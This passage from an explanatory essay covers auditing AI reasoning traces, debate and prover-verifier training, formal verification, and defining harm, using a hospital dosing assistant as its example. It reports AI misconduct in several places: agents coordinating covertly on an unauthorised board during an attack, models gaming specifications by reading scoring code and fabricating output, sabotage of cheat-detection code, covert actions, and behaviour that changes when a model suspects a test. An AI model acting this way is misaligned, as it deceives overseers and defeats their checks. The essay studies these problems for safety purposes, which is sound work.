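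On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a rival proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. That draft has the opposite problem, because mathematicians can read its roughly 900 pages but don't know whether it is valid. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, people who used AI to examine it have already found possible errors.

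How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what the proof is for. A hospital with a million-line proof that its assistant never exceeds the dose limit needs to understand only the statement and its assumptions. Mathematicians usually want more. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", the mathematician Terence Tao said, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules for the million-dollar prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, none of which a kernel can provide.

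### Predicting the next decision

Auditors can sometimes predict a system's mistakes by reading its traces. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan et al., 2026) gives an example in which two models calculate a stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old man. He gets one point for high blood pressure and one for diabetes, and both models correctly answer 2. The first model takes the high blood pressure from the clinical note, while the second infers it from raised creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An auditor who compares only the answers will pass both models, but one who reads the traces can predict that the second will miss high blood pressure in a patient with normal creatinine.

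The prediction is good only if the trace is faithful and the reader can tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text of a step reveals its importance. They used small versions of Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, on 180 mathematics problems:

1. The model solves a problem and writes out its steps.
2. The researchers cut the trace off before a given step and let the model finish it 50 times. The share of attempts that reach the original answer is an estimate of *V*.
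3. They do the same with the step included, which gives *Q*.
4. The step's importance, or "advantage", is *Q* − *V*. They call a step consequential if they can be 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

In one trace, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in very similar words. The first time, the probability of its final answer didn't change. The second time, it found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

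Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. The more capable judges did better than a baseline that used only how common such steps were, but scored far below the best result possible given the noise in the measurements. A judge they trained for this task came fairly close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but recovered only a small part of the available information when the answer was right.

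Many of the steps had little effect on the outcome. When the smallest model reasoned at length, 61% of its responses were already likely to end correctly before the first step and stayed that way throughout, compared with 24% when it didn't reason at length. Studying such a trace may therefore not reveal how the model reached its answer.

Advantage doesn't capture everything people mean by importance. In the dosing trace, the line 60 × 20 = 1,200 would score close to zero because the assistant would almost always write it anyway, yet the decision depends on it. The judges were also language models rather than people, though people may not do better. In 2025 Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg asked human readers which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. The readers chose correctly 29.3% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%.

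### Explanations and over-reliance

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this with tasks where people and an AI system were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. People who had the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations didn't improve their performance further, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

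In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues found much the same with language models, in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

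An average score can hide this effect. Suppose the dosing assistant is right about 90 orders out of 100, and a pharmacist accepts 80% of its decisions regardless of whether they are right. She accepts 72 good decisions and rejects two bad ones, so she is right 74 times. If explanations raise her acceptance rate to 95% for good and bad decisions alike, she is right 86 times, but she rejects an average of only 0.5 of the ten bad decisions instead of two. The hospital would see a large improvement in accuracy, although the pharmacist had become worse at catching bad decisions, which is what it employed her to do.

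In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the system made no significant difference. The average covers many different tasks and kinds of explanation, so it doesn't rule out that some kinds of explanation help.

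Explanations seem to help much more when they make an answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants had to find the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check, people over-relied on the advice less. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued the same year that, in general, explanations improve decisions only insofar as they let people verify the answer. The dosing trace does this because anyone can multiply 60 by 20. If the assistant instead wrote a fluent paragraph about a possible drug interaction, the pharmacist would have to look the interaction up, and if she was busy she might believe the paragraph without checking.

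### Sharing the audit among people and machines

No hospital can employ enough pharmacists to read every trace, so researchers have looked for ways to hand over part of the work to machines. TRUST divides each trace among many auditors. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) first described the procedure in an earlier paper, also called *TRUST*:

1. The system splits the trace into segments at five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations, and records which segments depend on which.
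2. It sends each segment to ordinary programs, language models or people, depending on the kind of step and its difficulty. Programs check arithmetic, for example.
3. Several auditors vote on each segment. They have to commit to their votes before anyone reveals one, so they can't copy each other.
4. A segment passes if enough auditors approve it, and the trace passes if the approved segments together carry enough weight.

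Each auditor sees only part of the trace, which protects the developer's trade secrets. A public ledger records the auditors' votes. The system pays auditors for correct votes and sometimes fines them for wrong ones.

As an illustration, Huang and colleagues assume that programs never err, that language models err 5% of the time and honest people 30% of the time, and that one human auditor in ten is malicious. A human vote is then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. By their formula, a majority vote of five people would be right about 73% of the time, and a majority vote of five language models 99.9% of the time.

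As with several proof checkers, that last figure assumes that the auditors err independently. Five copies of one model that all misread the same sentences would be right only 95% of the time, like a single auditor. Splitting the trace can also hide errors such as the "per dose" mistake. One auditor correctly confirms that a 1,000 mg dose is below 1,200 mg, and another correctly confirms that the child gets four doses a day, but neither adds up the doses.

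In Huang and colleagues' tests, TRUST was 72.4% accurate, 4% to 18% better than the alternatives, and it still worked when 20% of the auditors were corrupt. This is a useful improvement, but a hospital that relied on these audits would still get the wrong verdict more than a quarter of the time.

### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also try to make the record easier to audit. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with a prover-verifier game, based on an idea that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. Using school mathematics problems with known answers, they trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They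 then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and human judges with little time assessed the helpful solutions more and more accurately, even though the training had used only the small model as a judge. When the researchers trained a model for correct answers alone, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. However, the model trained to produce checkable solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct.

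The sneaky prover also improved, and people became worse at spotting its errors. A developer can decline to release that model, but ordinary training can produce something similar by accident. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that when they trained models to win human approval, people with only a few minutes per question accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 on programming problems. The prover-verifier game relied on known answers to train the verifier, and these often don't exist for the decisions that people most want to audit.

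### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested another approach in 2018. Two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, and each earns a reward for winning. The reward gives each system a reason to point out mistakes in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges who followed a debate answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for those who had only the questions.

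Debate works well when a false argument has a mistake that the opponent can point to. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a case where it doesn't, and called it the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument in 1,000 steps that a hospital's dosing software is safe, and one step is wrong. The honest debater has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but each step looks plausible and he can't tell which one is wrong. If the judge asks him to name it, he has one chance in a thousand of guessing correctly. Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

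The honest debater could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a valid argument. If the judge rules against anyone who can't locate the flaw, false conclusions will win, and if she accepts the general complaint, she will reject long but valid arguments. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a kernel checks every step, as it did with all 17 million lines of Alpöge's code. The problem arises when the steps are in ordinary language and assessing each one takes judgement.

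Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed the prover-estimator debate as a solution in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover can then challenge these probabilities as too high or too low, and the process repeats on a smaller claim until it reaches one that a person can judge directly.

The estimator doesn't have to locate the flaw. In the 1,000-step argument, it can give each step a probability of 99.9%, and a prover that can't locate the flaw can't show that any of these numbers is wrong. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the dishonest prover gains nothing by making the argument long.

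The same calculation is a problem for an honest prover with a valid 1,000-step argument, who may be unable to show that 99.9% is too low for any particular step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can be stable, because one weak piece does little harm, but a long chain in which every step must hold usually isn't. They also assume that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's, and that the person at the end judges the last claim correctly. Their theorem concerns the best strategies in this game, so it doesn't establish whether training would produce debaters that use them, or how often real questions have stable arguments.

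### Reconstructing an incident

After an incident, investigators can use a record that would have been too long for anyone to follow at the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and published its findings on 26 August. It established from the agents' records that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also concluded from the records that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

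Investigators can count the messages, but their judgement about the agents' aims relies on what the agents wrote, and therefore on how faithful that written reasoning was. METR's wording is suitably cautious about this. Even so, investigators would have learned much less about why so many agents took part from a log of final actions alone.

Someone who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 items would need almost 1,200 hours, about seven months of full-time work. Automated tools can narrow the search, though they aren't yet reliable. The 2026 version of TRUST includes a method for finding which agent in a group first caused a failure. It was right in 70% of cases, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods. A list of likely culprits is already useful in an investigation that takes weeks, because people can check each one against the record. To stop an attack in progress, a monitor would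 have to recognise the important messages while the agents were still writing them.

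## Why valid reasoning can serve the wrong values

An auditor may follow every line of a record, confirm that each step is valid and still object to the decision. Valid reasoning has to start from premises that come from somewhere else, and one of them is the system's aim. The objection to the values premise starts from this fact:

1. Valid steps carry truth from premises to conclusion, but they don't supply the premises.
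2. A trace that ends in an action needs a premise about what to pursue. The child's weight and the price of a medicine don't by themselves favour any dose.
3. Anyone can replace that premise with a different aim and derive a different action just as validly.
4. A perfect trace is therefore compatible with any aim that someone can write down.

In 1740, David Hume made the related point that writers on morality go from describing how things are to saying what people ought to do, without explaining how an "ought" follows from an "is". Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. In 1964, John Searle argued that a man who promises to pay five dollars has placed himself under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Critics replied that this relies on an unstated rule that people should keep their promises. Followers of Kant think that reason rules out some aims. Auditors don't have to settle this debate,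 because a proof checker will accept an aim as a premise whether or not the aim is rational.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a bolder claim, the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The argument from validity doesn't depend on this thesis, so even someone who expects very intelligent systems to be kind shouldn't treat their valid traces as evidence of kindness.

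### A valid trace that leaves a child in pain

Suppose the hospital now lets the dosing assistant choose doses itself. A child who weighs 20 kg is in pain after an operation, and the pharmacy sells a day's supply of the medicine in three sizes. Here are two traces with the same facts and different aims:

| Line | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The child weighs 20 kg, so the limit is 1,200 mg. | The same. |
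| 2 | Packs of 250, 500 and 1,000 mg cost £1, £2 and £4. | The same. |
| 3 | Only the 1,000 mg pack will relieve her pain. | The same. |
| 4 | Aim: the cheapest pack within the limit. | Aim: the cheapest pack within the limit that relieves her pain. |
| 5 | Give 250 mg. | Give 1,000 mg. |

Every step in both traces is valid, and a gate that enforces the dose limit will allow either dose. With trace A the child spends the night in pain, despite the statement in line 3 that 250 mg won't be enough. A hospital that counted only overdoses would not detect this problem.

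A written record lets a nurse who reads line 4 spot the problem at once. But a language model's preference for cheap packs may be spread across its weights and never appear as a line. If so, checking the other lines more carefully won't reveal it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about process reward models, which score a model's intermediate steps. According to the paper, the evidence supports using them on steps that someone can check one at a time, but doesn't show that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective.

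The hospital could have ended up with trace A in three ways. Its managers may have written down the wrong aim. They may have written down the right aim, but the assistant learned to pick the cheapest pack because it happened to relieve the pain in every training case. Or managers and parents may disagree about how much the hospital should spend on pain relief.

### The wrong aim written down

Few hospitals would tell an assistant only to minimise cost, but they could get the aim wrong in subtler ways. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes three. The written aim can include the right things but weight them wrongly, for example by giving cost too much weight relative to pain. It can use the wrong measure, such as how often a child asks for medicine, which doesn't work for babies, who can't ask. Or it can apply the right measure too narrowly, for example by counting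 pain only during the day.

A system games its specification when it scores well on the written aim by doing something nobody intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested for this in eight settings. In one, a model had to complete several tasks, but the file that should have described one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, read the scoring program and saw that it checked only the format of the answers. The model then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

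All the leading models in the study sometimes gamed their specifications in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and the two Claude models least. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before the training. Even so, the training that produces long written traces also seems to encourage gaming, which is awkward for advocates of auditable reasoning.

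### The right aim written down and another one learned

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a simple video game. The coin was in the same place in every training level. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It still avoided the obstacles on the way (*Institutional AI*, 2026). The agent was as skilful as before, but it had learned to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

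The reward was correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, so the data didn't favour either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example closer to auditing. A model learns to judge computer code from labels that are always right. It may learn to report whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say about it. The two policies give different answers only on code that fools the engineer, which is when an auditor most needs the truth.

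*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the known examples of such cases are mild and that many rely on very simple systems. In another example, agents that needed keys to open chests learned to hoard keys, and any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. This is a fair criticism of the old experiments, but being able to explain a mistake doesn't prevent a model from making it. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had detected that the article was missing when it wrote the summary.

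More worrying evidence came in 2025, when Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage code meant to detect cheating, although its training had never rewarded sabotage. This case is harder to classify because the reward was also faulty. It rewarded cheating, so this isn't purely a case of a model learning a correct aim badly.

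Formal verification has an advantage over ordinary testing here. A verifier checks the system's behavior against the written specification, regardless of the goal it has learned. If the specification required the agent to reach the coin in every possible level, a verifier that covered all the levels would find a counterexample even if no tester had thought of moving the coin. But this works only if the specification is right, so it would not help the managers who wrote "cheapest pack".

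### Aims that people dispute

Sometimes there is no single right aim to write down. One family may want their child to be free of pain, while another may accept some pain so that their child stays awake enough to talk. Both families can describe the medicine's effects accurately and reason validly, yet arrive at different doses.

AI companies have made different choices of this kind. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user preparing for a board meeting wants a paragraph that promises a 50% saving from cloud computing, with no caveats. They gave the requests to twelve models and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. Most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases. Claude models tended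 to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. Since the requests were designed to create conflict, the figures don't show how often models differ on everyday questions.

### Specifying harm

It is difficult to guard against wrong values by requiring that the system never cause harm, whatever else it pursues. Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed combining a world model, a specification and a verifier to make AI "guaranteed safe", discuss why. Whether a chatbot's advice will harm someone can depend on many facts about that person's life, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. The term is also vague, because people disagree about whether some cases count as harm.

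A measurable substitute for a goal may work until a system starts to optimise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the hospital measures pain by how often children complain. An assistant optimising for fewer complaints could sedate them instead of relieving their pain.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a formal definition as a starting point. It comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, and Joseph Halpern is an author of both papers. Each possible outcome *o* has a utility *u*(*o*) between 0 and 1 for the person affected, and there is a default utility *d*, roughly what that person could normally expect. An action harms the person if two conditions hold:

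- *u*(*o*) < *d*, where *o* is the actual outcome.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused *o* rather than a better outcome *o*′, so *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′).

An action usually counts as the cause of an outcome if the alternative action would have led to a different one. This test can fail when something else would have produced the same outcome. For example, if Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him, he would have died even without the heart attack, yet it surely harmed him. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack counts as the cause.

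To apply the definition to the child, suppose her utility is 0.9 if the medicine relieves her pain, 0.4 if she gets 250 mg and 0.2 if she gets nothing. If *d* is 0.9, because children on the ward normally get adequate relief, the assistant has harmed her. A manager might reply that the proper default is no treatment, which makes *d* 0.2. Since 0.4 is above 0.2, the first condition fails and there is no harm. The dispute is entirely about the value of *d*, since the arithmetic is trivial.

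Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They also think people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient through euthanasia may be disagreeing about the default.

The conclusion also depends on which alternatives are considered. In one example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car hits a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares this only with doing nothing, which would have been worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him, and that he could then have avoided any injury. The definition clarifies the disagreement but, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't settle who is right.

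*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a rival definition of harm that compares an action with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that, if following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them does no harm under this definition, even when the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction.

People can often agree on a definition of harm for a single narrow use. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that helps experts classify things, and defines harm as an expert getting a case wrong with the software's help that they would have gotten right alone. Its method looks for settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses. This definition is a workable safety specification for that software, but it couldn't be used for a general-purpose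 chatbot.

Some researchers think nobody can write a complete specification. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that human preferences are too vague and too dependent on context to write down in full. Robin Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, uses information theory to argue that no system can have a complete specification of harm if something outside the specification determines what harm is. Dalrymple and colleagues put a specification of everything people might want, in all contexts, at the top of their eight-level scale, but most of their practical proposals need much less.

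### Narrow prohibitions and overlapping specifications

Developers can avoid defining harm by proving only that a system never does specific things. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. People with very different values can agree on such rules, and this is probably the best use of formal guarantees for preventing particular disasters.

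But a prohibition rules out only some actions, and the system's aim still determines which of the others it takes. The dose limit is a good prohibition, and trace A obeys it. Some dangers are also hard to express as a list of forbidden acts. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asks how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. A developer could forbid particular threats or lies, but a manipulative message may contain neither.

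Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications at once. A system could then take only the actions that all of them allow. Suppose a pharmacist's specification allows any dose up to 1,200 mg and a pain specialist's requires between 900 and 1,400 mg. Both allow 900 to 1,200 mg, which permits the 1,000 mg pack and rules out the 250 mg one. If an anaesthetist who worries about drowsiness then sets a maximum of 800 mg, no dose satisfies all three.

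When specifications disagree, the right response depends on whether it is safe to do nothing. An assistant can leave a disputed email unsent and ask somebody. But a child in pain is worse off for every hour the assistant waits, so a disagreement on the ward has to go quickly to a person who can decide. Specifications can also share an omission, much as lean4lean shared a bug with Lean's official kernel because it copied the kernel's design. If three managers each write a specification and none mentions pain, all three specifications will allow 250 mg.

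Finding where two specifications disagree is useful even when it doesn't show which dose is right. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems search for cases in which two candidate specifications differ. A hospital could do this before it installs the assistant, and show the cases to doctors and parents so they can debate them.

### Risk limits by public deliberation

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend collective deliberation, which might produce a maximum yearly rate for accidents of a given severity. ARIA has funded six teams to connect the technical side of its Safeguarded AI programme with society's values, including through procedures for deliberation.

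Deliberation gives a limit more legitimacy than a company's private choice would have. It doesn't guarantee that there is a consistent choice to find. Suppose parents, nurses and managers rank three priorities for the ward:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Relief | Alertness | Cost |
| Nurses | Alertness | Cost | Relief |
| Managers | Cost | Relief | Alertness |

Two of the three groups put relief above alertness, two put alertness above cost, and two put cost above relief. Majority voting therefore cannot rank the three, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The groups might resolve it by talking until some change their minds, or by agreeing to give one group the final say.

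Organisers can also leave out whatever divides people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants agreed on most of them, and the organisers left out statements without enough support across groups. That is a sensible way to produce rules that many people can accept, but users will still ask the chatbot about subjects the rules omit.

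### Disputing written aims

People can at least criticize an aim that is written down. OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow in its Model Spec. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched it for contradictions. They extracted 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour, then used a language model to look for pairs of rules with equal authority that could apply in the same situation but that no single response could satisfy. This produced 13 candidate pairs, and people confirmed five.

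One of the five contradictions involves a user who asks a model to add comments to some code and return only the code. One rule requires the model not to change anything the user didn't ask it to change, and another requires code to run without syntax errors. If the original code contains a syntax error, the model has to break one of the rules. Xie and colleagues reported all five contradictions to OpenAI, whose developers responded positively and began internal discussions. Outsiders could do this only because the aims were public. But the method can't find a bad aim that contradicts nothing, such as "choose the cheapest pack".

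Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English because a formal translation tends to blur the difference between "may", "should" and "must". Formal translation is unreliable even when the intended meaning is fairly clear. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the best of six models wrote a correct formal specification for 77.8% of a set of programming problems.

Rules written in English leave more room for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec. Any two of the judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same wording. Two honest auditors could likewise reach different verdicts from the same rule and record.

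### Models that reason from written principles

Developers can also train a model to consult written aims as it reasons. OpenAI introduced a method for this, deliberative alignment, in 2024. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes giving a strong reasoning model a request and the relevant policies, then having it write a chain of thought and an answer. Developers then train the same model or another one on these examples. In OpenAI's version, the trained model must recall the policies without seeing them.

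In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used this method to reduce covert actions. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that people need, for instance by hiding that it broke a rule. The researchers wrote a short set of principles, including one against covert actions and strategic deception, and trained two OpenAI models to reason from them. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

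This is good evidence that training on written principles can change what a model does as well as what it writes. Instructions alone are less reliable. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular exploit, gaming almost disappeared in a task about recording sales but fell much less in programming tasks. They add that developers in real use often won't know which exploits to forbid.

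Schoen and colleagues' training made the models follow a principle that few people would dispute. The training can't help developers choose principles, and a model trained to reason from the managers' rule about cheap packs might apply that rule just as openly.

The low rates are also hard to interpret because the models often wrote that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues altered the models' reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested. The more aware the models were, the fewer covert actions they took, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

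This effect could be large. A model that never acts covertly when it recognises a test, but does so 10% of the time when it doesn't, would have a measured rate of 0.4% if it recognised 96% of the tests. That is the same as o3's rate after training. Nothing suggests that o3's behaviour was this extreme, but the measured rate alone can't rule it out.

Reading the traces for signs of test awareness helps only to a point. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in their eight settings. They treat this rate as a lower limit on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and because for most leading models the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, or none of it.

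## Why a verified system can fail in unfamiliar conditions

Even if the hospital writes down the right aim and its engineers prove that the dosing assistant pursues it, the proof relies on assumptions about the ward. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a verified system can still do harm if its requirements are wrong, like the managers' rule about cheap packs, or if its assumptions are false. False assumptions are a particular risk for AI, because the makers of a robot know only part of what it will encounter, whereas the makers of an ordinary program know what kind of machine it will run on.

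### Two kinds of guarantee

A proof about the dosing assistant has this form:

for every input *x*, if *x* meets the assumptions *A*, then property *P* holds.

Here *A* might be that the patient is a child older than one month and that the scale reads at most 5% too high. *P* might be that an approved dose is at most 60 mg per kilogram of actual body weight. The theorem covers only inputs that meet *A*, so if the scale reads 50% too high, the assistant can approve any dose and the theorem is still true.

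Testing can support a different kind of guarantee. Give each decision a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The hospital tests the assistant on one mix of cases and then uses it on another. The total variation distance between the two mixes is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of cases. If 30% of the test patients but 40% of the real ones are under two years old, the distance is at least 0.1. Then:

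expected loss in use ≤ expected loss in testing + total variation distance

When the mix of cases changes, some become more common and others rarer. The distance between the old and new mixes is the amount of probability that moves. At worst, it moves from cases the assistant always gets right to cases it always gets wrong. If the loss is 1% in testing and the distance is 0.1, the expected loss in use is at most 11%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser bound that doubles the distance, which would give 21% plus an allowance for the limited size of the sample.

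A proof still holds after any change in how often cases occur, as long as they all meet *A*, while a statistical bound allows for a few cases of any new kind. If an attacker sends only cases that the assistant gets wrong, the distance may be close to 1, which makes the bound useless, but a proof still covers every attack that stays within *A*. The hospital can't calculate the distance to next year's patients in advance, and it may not know whether *A* holds either.

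### Forty-four pounds and a newborn

A child weighs 44 pounds, which is 20 kg. A nurse reads 44 from a scale that someone has set to pounds and types it into a field for kilograms. The assistant calculates a daily limit of 60 × 44 = 2,640 mg. The doctor works from the same record and orders 2,400 mg. The assistant approves the order, although it is twice the true limit of 1,200 mg. The more cautious version, which stops at 57 mg per recorded kilogram, approves it too, because 57 × 44 is 2,508. Its proof allowed for a scale that reads 5% too high, but the recorded weight is 120% too high.

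The doctor isn't an independent check, since she and the assistant both relied on the same wrong number.

Now suppose that a newborn's weight is correctly recorded as 3 kg and the doctor orders 150 mg. The assistant approves the order because it is below the limit of 180 mg. But the researchers who set the limit had studied only children older than one month. Newborns clear many medicines more slowly because their livers and kidneys are immature, so a dose that is safe per kilogram for an older child can build up in a newborn's blood.

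Weighing the first child again would reveal the mistake, but weighing the newborn again wouldn't help, because all the newborn's data are correct. To see the problem, someone has to know which patients the rule was for. If the engineers include the age range in *A*, a program can check it before every approval. If only the pharmacists who wrote the rule know the age range, the proof may succeed without anyone noticing that it's missing from *A*.

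The newborn example also shows a weakness of the statistical guarantee. It limits only the average error rate, so it can hold even when the assistant fails an entire group of patients. Suppose the hospital opens a newborn unit that accounts for 10% of orders. If the assistant gets every newborn's order wrong and 1% of the others, its overall error rate is 10.9%, which is within the 11% that the bound allows.

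### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification was unlikely to produce strong guarantees against the most serious dangers of AI in the near term. He pointed out that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prediction about a particular patient or city would need accurate data about its present state, which people usually can't get. In 2022 the most advanced simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

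Dickson also discussed the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50% to about 40%.

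Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe AI with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied that the basic laws of physics that govern ordinary life are already known. Engineers in each field also have models tested against experiments, and they know where these models apply. People cross millions of bridges every day because such models work. He added that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, since engineers can design new ones whose safety is easy to prove.

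The appeal to fundamental physics is the weakest part of this reply. Someone who knows the equations for every atom in a child's body still doesn't know where the atoms are, and couldn't calculate what they will do. The point about design is much stronger. Dickson objected that nobody can predict which DNA sequences will harm people. Omohundro agreed, but proposed machines that make DNA only when an authority has digitally signed the sequence. A proof that a machine checks signatures requires a model of the machine, not of human biology. Biologists still have to determine whether the authority signs only harmless sequences.

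Some proofs do cover physical behaviour, though Dickson knew of none that gave the kind of guarantee he was criticising. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues verified parts of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are on course to collide. Their proof covers how the aircraft move as well as how the software runs. It is useful, but because it assumes that the aircraft follow the advice and have no mechanical faults, it doesn't guarantee that they won't collide.

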